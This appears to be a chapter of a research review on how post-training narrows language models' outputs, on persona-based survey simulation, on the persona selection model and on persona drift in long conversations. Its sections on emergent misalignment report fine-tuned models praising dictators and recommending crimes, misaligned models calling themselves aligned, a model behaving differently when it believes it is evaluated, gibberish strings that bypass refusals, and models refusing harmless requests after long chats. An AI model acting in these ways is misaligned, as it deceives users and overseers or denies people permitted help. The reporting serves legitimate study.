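To see whether post-training causes the problem, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The five targets included a fair coin, a 70/30 split and an even spread over five options. After instruction tuning, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The base models were not good samplers either, and all three failed on the uneven five-option targets. In one clear exception to the trend, the tuned Llama model matched the 70/30 split almost exactly, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.15 for its base model.

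Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, so this kind of collapse can occur without learning from ratings. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the error grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone. More training is not enough by itself to cause the rise. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and had trillions of further tokens of ordinary training, but its error was only 0.168.

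The comparison of the three families has a weakness. The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt, because they follow bare instructions unreliably, while the tuned models got the plain request in their chat template. Another experiment removes this difference. If $\theta_{base}$ stands for the base model's parameters and $\tau$ for everything that tuning added to them, one can build in-between models with parameters

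$$\theta_{base} + \alpha\tau$$

An α of 0 gives the base model and an α of 1 gives the tuned one. An α of 1.25 moves the model a quarter further than tuning did, in the same direction. All versions received the same prompt with worked examples. The table gives the average error.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
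| Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Since only the parameters changed, the tuning must have caused the rise. This is the study's best evidence that instruction tuning damages sampling, although it comes from only two small models.

### Describing a population instead of sampling from it

GPT-4o had an average error of 0.52 on the five targets when it gave one answer per call. When it wrote out 20 draws in one reply, or stated the probabilities, the error was 0.03.

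The likely reason is the same as for verbalized sampling. A description of the spread of answers is a single response, so a model can give its most likely response and still convey the whole spread.

The lists of 20 support this reading. Across ten separate calls, GPT-4o put the items in almost the same order each time, and its coin tosses tended to alternate. The model was composing a list with the right proportions rather than drawing at random. The collapse returned when the requested list had only one item. The base version of Llama 3.1 could also write reasonably accurate lists, so this ability does not come from post-training.

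It also explains why teaching the model a procedure for random choice failed. With one prompt, GPT-4o had to draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. In 200 calls, all its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A even though it followed the procedure correctly.

On 100 Pew survey questions with five-point answer scales, the researchers compared pooling the answers of 100 personas with asking once, without personas, for the percentage of Americans who would choose each option. They also tried a compromise for users who need an answer from each simulated person. It keeps the personas but varies the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the place of the persona in the prompt, which gives 36 combinations. The figures are average errors against the real survey results.

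| | Pooled personas | Pooled personas, reworded prompts | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Describing roughly halved GPT-4o's error. Copying the personas' six facts from people who had actually answered each question did not help, and the error was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, describing was more accurate than using personas, with an error of 0.34 against 0.49. Still, an error of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the answers are in the wrong place, which would be a poor result for a real poll.

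A description is also hard to trust when no survey exists to check it against. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for the probability that a given traveler would fly to each of 300 American airports. With repeated asking, each model soon produced much the same favorites, but these differed from model to model. Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters named the same top destination for only 6 of 20 traveler profiles. Changing the model usually affected the answers more than changing the prompt did. The study included no human travel data, so it cannot show which model was closest to the truth.

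Rewording the prompts cut GPT-4o's error by 21% at no extra cost. Randomly changing spacing and punctuation barely reduced the error, nor did raising the temperature to 1.5. Some of the variety added by rewording was meaningful. On 25 questions where the comparison was possible, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans had the same direction as the real gap 76% of the time, up from 64%.

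The meaning of the individual answers is less clear. A simulated person who supports a policy when "strongly agree" is listed first and opposes it when that option is listed last has no settled opinion, even if the overall result is more accurate. Jang and colleagues do not know why the order of the options changes answers that otherwise hardly vary.

### A narrow default and a lost ability

Pooling personas also assumes that the model can take any side when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish two possible failures. In *default collapse*, a model nearly always takes one side when the prompt doesn't specify a view. In *steerability loss*, it can no longer take the other side when the prompt asks for it. A model that nearly always recommends meat dishes by default but writes an excellent vegan menu on request would show default collapse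 without steerability loss.

The researchers tested this with questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the days open. Each question belongs to one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against loyalty to the group, and offers one action for each side. They trained a separate copy of a model towards each side of each dimension, for twelve runs in total. They then tested the copies on questions they had kept out of training, including all those about work and family.

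The tests at each point in training were:

- The default test asked the question with no view specified.
- The steering test told the model to follow one side's principle without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both sides when told to.
- The recognition test asked which of the two actions fitted a stated principle, again for both sides.

The figures below are averages for Llama 3.1. The last column shows the effect of a further round of training on recognition questions only.

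| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50% is an average over runs trained in opposite directions. After SFT, the model chose the side it was trained on for almost every question, regardless of the instruction. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern, and results were as bad on work and family as on the trained topics.

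A model's default answers can collapse while the model remains steerable, and the clearest evidence comes from DPO. GPT-4.1 mini's default answers collapsed almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty. With a strong penalty (β = 2), the model could still be steered on more than 80% of the questions, but with a weak one (β = 0.05) it could be steered on fewer than 25%. Developers can therefore give a model a firm default and keep it able to argue the other side.

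Disagreement among raters did less than one might hope to keep minority views in the model's answers. With RLHF and a very weak penalty, Llama took the trained side on 92% of questions when the simulated raters all favored it, and on 93% when a quarter of the preference labels favored the other side. The figure fell to 70% only when the labels split 55 to 45. As the theory predicts, training amplified small reward gaps, so a sizable minority view can disappear from a model's default answers.

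### Failing to recognize a view or refusing to express it

A model that won't take the other side may not recognize which answer that side would give, or may recognize the answer and still withhold it. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures came with recognition failures. In a smaller share, the model recognized the view correctly but refused to express it. The recovery in the table fits this account, since training on recognition alone restored steerability and left the default mostly unchanged.

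The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the recognition and steering tests have nearly the same format. Both show the same two actions and ask for A or B. A model that has learned to pick the trained side whenever it sees such a pair would fail both tests, even if it understood the other view. The researchers acknowledge that practice on recognition questions could improve steering simply because the prompts look alike. After recognition training, seven of the twelve models also put less than a fifth of their probability on the letters A and B, although steerability was just as high in the other five, which still used the letters normally.

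The model's free-form answers suggest that much of the opposing view survived training. An AI judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. When told to argue against its training, Llama scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after it. The trained model could still argue for a view it almost never chose in the multiple-choice test. Steerability fell much less in prose than in that test, where it dropped from 88% to 0.9%. Stronger penalties also didn't consistently preserve steerability in prose. After RLHF, runs with fairly strong penalties were less steerable than the run with the weakest.

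A smaller experiment used real survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Before any one-sided training, the model already gave the liberal answer to 82% of the questions and could be steered to both sides on only 46%, so a simulation of conservative voters would have started at a disadvantage. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, which conflicts with the idea that the two always fall together. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%. It is therefore a promising repair, though why it works is uncertain.

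These models were all trained on one value at a time, with one side always treated as correct. Commercial post-training mixes many goals and usually includes examples of following instructions, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

### Training towards a chosen mix of views

Recognition training leaves the default narrow. For questions on which a developer wants several views to appear, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to the usual objective. Let $q$ be the mix of views that the developer wants, such as half for each side, and $p$ the mix that the model's answers actually express. In the notation used earlier, with λ as the weight of the new penalty, training maximizes

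$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) - \lambda\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

If ordinary preference training would lead to the mix $p_R$, the best mix under the new objective gives each view $s$ a share of

$$p^*(s) \propto p_R(s)^{1-a}\,q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}$$

Suppose ordinary training would produce one view 95% of the time, and the developer wants an even split. The result is about 81% to 19% if λ equals β, and about 57% to 43% if λ is nine times β.

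The formula changes only how often each view appears. Answers that express the same view keep the relative probabilities that ordinary training would have given them. A model could therefore present both sides of a debate fairly and still use the same two or three arguments for each side every time.

The practical version, *stance-distribution matching*, uses an AI judge to rate where each sampled answer falls between the two sides. Estimating the mix of stances for each question would take too many samples, so the method pools the ratings of all questions on the same dimension. This makes it less useful for surveys, because a model can meet a half-and-half target by always taking one side on some questions and always taking the other side on the rest.

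In two trial runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the mix on one dimension moved towards its target while training rewarded one side of another dimension. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The rewarded side came to dominate its own dimension, reaching 97% and 91%. The trials did not test whether the models could still take either side on request.

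### What a persona prompt changes

Persona prompts had too much effect on a large European survey, although the studies so far might suggest that they have too little. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, described 14,000 real respondents from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each description had 31 items, including the person's country, age, health and answers to 21 questions about personal values. The models then answered 15 other questions from the survey, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the respondents' own.

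The study measured how much of the variance in the answers could be predicted from the description. The predictable share corresponds roughly to variance between personas, and the remainder to variance within them. All figures are fractions of the variance in the human answers.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
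| Not predictable from the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Simulated people from different groups differed from each other far more than real people do, while those from the same group differed far less. Gemini's overall spread looks almost realistic only because the exaggerated differences between groups make up for the missing disagreement within them, so checking the overall spread alone would not reveal either error.

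Repeated calls to GPT-5-mini did not restore the missing disagreement, adding variation equal to only 12% of what the persona leaves unexplained in people. Gemini ran at temperature 0, where repeated calls should give nearly identical answers. The models also relied heavily on a few items in the description, typically those closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential item from GPT-5-mini's prompt, the next most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. The simulated answers correlated only weakly with those of the person they were meant to represent, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

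Real people also combine opinions in ways that the models rarely reproduce. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured its distance from the nearest simulated person. In their main tests, all six models did worse on this measure than a crude method that picks each answer separately, based on how often real people gave it, and so ignores every connection between a person's opinions.

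Newer models are somewhat better at drawing at random, though not consistently. When Jang and colleagues tested models with numbers between 1 and 100, GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer appeared in only 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. But even GPT-5.4 produced too little disagreement when Lam and colleagues used it to simulate 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore. Its average answers were moderately close to the real ones, about 0.4 standard deviations away. Yet almost all the simulated people agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, while real opinion was divided, and almost none thought theft could ever be justified. The researchers had to leave seven of the 27 questions out of one analysis because the simulated answers did not vary at all.

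A model that settles on one answer suits an individual character such as the ship's doctor, at least for a single question. Over many questions, the character may become a caricature whose every opinion follows from one or two words in his description. The problem is different for a persona that stands for a group. "A rural Republican in his sixties" describes millions of people, and the model tends to give all of them the same opinion. A longer description turns the group into a more specific character, but it doesn't restore the disagreement among its members. Suchecki and Florès would therefore use simulated respondents to try out a questionnaire or compare broad groups, but not to predict what an individual will say or how people within a group differ.

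## The assistant as a character learned from text

The default Assistant has a recognizable manner and a fairly steady set of values even without a prompt describing it, unlike the personas in a survey simulation. Marks and colleagues proposed the *persona selection model* in February 2026 to explain where this character comes from. In their account, a network learns during pre-training to portray the people, fictional characters and machines that appear in its text. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. If they are right, people can predict much of what an AI system does by asking what the Assistant would do.

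Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea as their own. Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict text comes to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written it. That same year, janus, whose remarks on RLHF began the debate about mode collapse, described the network as a simulator, distinct from the characters it simulates. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) proposed describing chatbots as role-playing, so that words like "believes" apply to the role and not to the network. In 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that developers had barely defined the assistant's role when they first invented it, which left models to fill it in from whatever text they had seen. The 2026 post by Marks and colleagues names the idea, surveys experiments and discusses how much the idea leaves out.

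### Guessing who is speaking

A base model has to account for a text's author as well as the characters in it. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* gives the example of an email that moves a board meeting and asks everyone to read the quarterly accounts beforehand. The writer is probably an executive's assistant who wants an orderly meeting, and the rest of the email should sound like that person.

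This can be put as a formula. Let $w_k$ be the weight that the model gives to character $k$, and $p_k(y|x)$ the probability that this character would answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The model's own probability for the answer is then

$$p(y|x) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(y|x)$$

Training on an example in which $x$ gets the answer $y$ works like evidence about the speaker. In the strictest version, the weights follow Bayes's rule:

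$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\,p_k(y|x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y|x)}$$

Suppose the training examples show a programmer who adds a security hole that nobody asked for. The numbers below are invented.

| | Careful programmer | Careless programmer | Malicious programmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of adding such a hole | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| Weight before training | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| After one example | 71.7% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
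| After three examples | 0.1% | 27.0% | 72.9% |

Carelessness is much more common than malice, so it gains more from the first example. Malice overtakes it later because a careless programmer would sometimes have got the code right. Marks and colleagues consider the strict rule somewhat too strong for the evidence, but they use the same reasoning throughout. They ask what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

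### From insecure code to praise for dictators

The best-known evidence is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. In one example, a user is building an app that collects patients' symptoms and insurance details. The answer completes the program with a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data.

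The fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of its answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. On the persona account, a person who secretly adds security holes to a patient's app probably means harm, unlike one who writes them for a class because the teacher asked.

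That second control matters to the argument, but it does not always work. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers without the educational framing, but by the end of training this difference no longer appeared in its answers.

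Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on data other than code can have the same effect. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and conveys much less than a written example, the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents. In its reasoning, o3-mini sometimes named a new role for itself, such as a "bad boy persona".

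*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a simpler explanation in its subtitle, that any careless fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this does not fully explain the misalignment. When they repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The misalignment caused by insecure code was also easy to undo, since about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it.

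Training a model on a harmless quirk can also affect its answers to unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to use outdated bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states.

### Asking for the bad behavior

If a model learns from what a training example implies about the speaker, a developer can change what it learns by changing the request that the example answers. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it when the model goes into use. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

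Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the method on two harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned to answer unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often in capitals.

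Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behavior in each. The meaning of the instruction mattered, since a prompt that described code with subtle errors worked but a similarly worded one that left out the errors did not.

A name can carry the same information as an explicit instruction. The researchers taught a small Qwen model that Bob answers in Spanish and Alice answers in capitals. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers with "You are Bob" in the prompt. This reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at reducing how much it learned to use capitals.

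Tan and colleagues explain this without appealing to characters. An instruction that asks for Spanish makes a Spanish answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. This fits the persona account, since an answer that the prompt already explains reveals little about the speaker. But the explanation would also hold if the model had no characters, so the Spanish result is weaker evidence for the persona account than it first seems.

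Models trained with inoculation still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and a system prompt about writing code could bring the misalignment back.

The persona account does not easily explain the result from one of the three datasets. This dataset consisted of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also made the model misaligned, while a matching set of popular tastes did not. Few people with such unpopular tastes want to harm humanity. Perhaps these answers are typical of someone who enjoys provoking others, but that explanation was offered only after the result was known.

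### Telling the model about the assistant

If the Assistant is a character, training the model on statements about the Assistant should change its behavior, even when no training example demonstrates the change. Similarly, a novelist can learn about a character from a description as well as from dialogue.

Marks and colleagues cite two experiments of this kind. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", with no examples of Pangolin's responses. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints, a kind of label in Python code, only when it is being evaluated. The model began adding them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

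These experiments are harder to explain as the spread of a practiced habit, because the models had no practice. However, the behaviors were small and easy to describe, so a model might just recall a fact and act on it. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to character. They added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text, and the resulting assistants behaved better or worse accordingly.

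### Villains who call themselves good

If training on bad examples makes a model adopt a villainous character it has already learned, one might expect the same character each time. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on six harmful datasets. They showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer.

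| Training data | Picked the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, financial and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All six models behaved badly. Three identified themselves as misaligned, while the other three, including the one trained on insecure code, always identified themselves as aligned. Supporters of the persona account could explain the second group as villains who lie about themselves, but the account did not predict which datasets would produce liars.

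It also matters whether a human or a model wrote the bad examples. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked whether ordinary human writing can cause emergent misalignment. They found that relevant content is not enough, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing typical of model-written text plays an important part. Wang and colleagues likewise got broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These results suggest that the speaker's character is not all that matters, because otherwise a human villain's words should work at least as well as a model's imitation of them.

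Marks and colleagues list some difficulties for their own account. Assistants make mistakes that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no and then corrected itself. Strings of apparent gibberish can make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. Marks and colleagues explain that the network is portraying the Assistant badly, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who says so. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it risks counting human-like behavior as evidence for the account without counting inhuman behavior as evidence against it.

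A commenter on LessWrong raised a similar objection. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so the persona account could also have explained the result if training on such code had left the model's values intact. Marks and colleagues replied that the insecure code in the training examples looks deliberate. They estimated that about a sixth of the examples include an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. They added that the account only requires malice to become more common than it was before training. The commenter conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away.

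As the toy table shows, the outcome depends on the starting weights and on how often each kind of programmer leaves a security hole. Nobody has measured either for a real model, so the two sides could not settle the matter. The account also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. After 6,000 examples, the strict rule would leave almost no weight on anyone but the malicious programmer, yet most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still acceptable.

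### Does anything besides the character have aims?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might also influence what it does. In what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the network is like a simulation engine, and only the characters inside the simulation have goals. The best argument for this view is that adapting existing machinery is easier than building a second kind, much as evolution made wings and flippers from the same forelimb bones. Pre-training has already produced machinery for portraying people who pursue goals, and nearly all of post-training consists of conversations in which a knowledgeable, decent person could have given the answers.

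The opposite view is that the network has alien aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. Its symbol is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. The RLHF Book traces the image to December 2022, when a Twitter user drew GPT-3 as the monster and its post-trained version as the same monster holding a smiley mask. Supporters of this view can point to programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, starting from random parameters and with no human games to imitate. Rewards can evidently create goal-directed behavior with no character behind it, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did when the drawing appeared.

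An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened.

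In an experiment that bears on the dispute, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. Heads would mean a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails would mean helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favored the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user.

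This rules out the idea that a post-trained model merely predicts text and shows the Assistant's traits only in the Assistant's turns. It does not show that the network has aims of its own, because the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other voices. The observed preferences also matched the Assistant's, whereas a hidden alien agent might be expected to have different ones.

Another objection is that even if the assistant is a character, post-training may not merely select it. Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway and colleagues (2025) in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. They also cite a comparison in which just under 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concerned refusals, questions about the model's emotions and the chat template. So post-training adds some new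 things, though most of what researchers can identify inside the network was there before.

Nadaf's main experiment seems to support selection. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the network during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But Nadaf found those directions in a model that had already been post-trained, so they may not have formed during pre-training. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

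*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the account is roughly true but will probably fail as training continues. A reasoning model may propose an answer, write "wait", propose another and pick the best. Personality can affect which answers it proposes and picks, but the procedure itself is not part of any character. Heavy reinforcement learning would also take the Assistant into situations that no one in the training text has faced, where its values probably would not develop as a person's would. Marks and colleagues did not find that the account predicted behavior any worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become much less useful.

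### Where the voices come from

On the persona account, an assistant's repertoire of voices comes from human text, and helpfulness training mostly determines which one it uses by default. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), post-training shifts weight towards the assistant without eliminating this repertoire.

A base model's answers can vary between characters and within each one, as in a survey simulation. Moving nearly all the weight to the Assistant removes the variety between characters. That shift also helps explain why Yun and colleagues got more varied answers without the chat template, since the template signals that the Assistant is about to speak. Without the template, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" as part of a code file.

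Persona selection does not fully explain why an assistant's answers are so similar, because selecting a character should preserve the variety within it. Selecting the ship's doctor would not make him tell the same joke every time. The sameness must also have other causes, such as raters' preference for familiar answers. The bearish essay overstates the loss of variety when it links persona selection to mode collapse and concludes that the model can no longer produce other kinds of text. Verbalized sampling recovered much of the lost variety without retraining, and models that lost steerability in Dierking and colleagues' tests could still argue for the opposing view in prose.

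Post-training also changes the other voices, besides making them less prominent. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a described attribute, such as gender, changes a model's answers. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the differences between genders in all three tasks. The effects generally kept their direction, so training mostly strengthened or weakened contrasts already present in the base model.

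Harmful fine-tuning can change which character a model adopts by default and also make the other characters it plays cruder and less consistent. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. The share of answers at either end of the scale was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. On a personality questionnaire, the figures were 30%, 27% and 60%. Repeated answers by the same character also became less stable, although training on secure code caused much of that loss too.

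### Results that would count against the account

Marks and colleagues list "What, precisely, is a persona?" among their open questions, and without a precise answer their theory is hard to refute. The most useful tests would have a prediction fixed in advance. One commenter on their post suggested inventing an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and training a model on documents about him. If training selects whole characters, then further training that rewards the model only for liking the beach should also make it express a liking for football and Renaissance art. If it never did, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

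One test of this general kind already supports the account. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it. Someone who gives harmful advice on four subjects is more likely to mean harm than someone who does so on one, so bad data that covers more subjects should shift the assistant's character more.

If post-training only selects and refines what the base model already learned, the base model should show much of how the assistant trained from it will behave. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) addresses this question. The account would be less plausible if important traits of an assistant regularly had no counterpart in its base model, or if human-written examples of a trait kept failing where model-written ones succeeded.

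The claim that the character is the only source of aims would be false if a model steadily pursued the same goal while playing characters who had no reason to share it, and if that goal could not be traced to the Assistant. The coin tosses meet only the first of these two conditions.

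## Long conversations: how well do roles last?

A model that plays a persona well in its first answer may have lost it by the fiftieth. For example, a gruff ship's doctor might turn into a polite modern adviser after an hour of questions about recipes, which would be drift *towards* the default Assistant. A model can also drift *away* from the default Assistant during a long task. Researchers call both "persona drift", although a user who wants the doctor and a company that wants its standard assistant worry about opposite changes.

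### How researchers measure drift

One way to measure drift is to ask the same question before a conversation and again at later points. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) do this with simulated clients who talk to an adviser, asking each client about its concerns, emotions and motivations. They define drift as one minus the embedding similarity between the client's answer before the conversation and its later answer. Such questions should stay outside the conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them. Researchers can copy the conversation up to a chosen point, ask the question in the copy and then discard the copy.

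This measure counts every change as a fault. A client who arrives anxious and leaves reassured counts as drift, even if a good actor would have played the scene the same way. A measure can also miss real drift, because a model may describe its role correctly after it has stopped playing it. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with observers' ratings of their conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-descriptions of strongly marked personas rose by 0.20 points on average, while the observers' ratings fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

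A second method uses a judge, usually another language model, to score what the character says at each turn. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used a five-point scale for the character's knowledge, its style and whether it stayed in character. One of the researchers also scored a sample of the answers. The judge's scores for these three qualities were within one point of the researcher's 94% of the time. The two agreed little more often than chance would predict on which of two answers to a general request was better. A judge can also mistake a dull topic for a lost persona, because a question like "How far is it from the North Pole to the South Pole?" gives a gruff ship's doctor little chance to sound gruff.

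The third method compares the character's answers with those of the same model without a persona. This can distinguish a return to the default Assistant from a general loss of quality, but the model without a persona may also change over a long conversation. In some of Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, its answers got worse in later rounds too. Two sets of answers can become more similar because both have deteriorated.

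### Assigned roles that fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave pairs of chatbots instructions and let them talk to each other. Models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers proposed that this happens because a model's attention to its opening instructions weakens as the conversation grows. Because the two chatbots also influence each other, this design cannot separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the partner.

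Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided the problem by sending every model the same prepared user messages. They tested seven models, from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, in eight fictional roles, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation had 102 rounds. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, values and favorite books. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

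The characters lasted much longer in the interviews. Their fidelity scores fell significantly below the starting level only in the final rounds, whereas in the conversations about ordinary requests this happened by round 7 and the scores never recovered. On the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), the models drifted away from the characters' known profiles and towards the profiles they have without a persona. A text-mining tool also found 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing the characters' answers from ordinary ones after the full conversations than at the start.

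Fading made the models safer in one respect, because models with a persona were at first more willing to answer harmful requests than models without one. Gemma 3, playing Lestat, was asked a question about causing pain. It answered in character at the start but refused after 102 rounds. After long interviews, the models also refused more harmless requests, such as one about staging a massacre for a television show. For other uses, fading is a failure. A tutor told to teach by asking questions may start giving correct answers instead, so the student no longer has to think.

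Larger models kept their roles better, but the loss remained significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prepared messages did not depend on what the character had just said, so the conversations were less natural than real ones. The conversations were also longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats, although many users will reach round 7.

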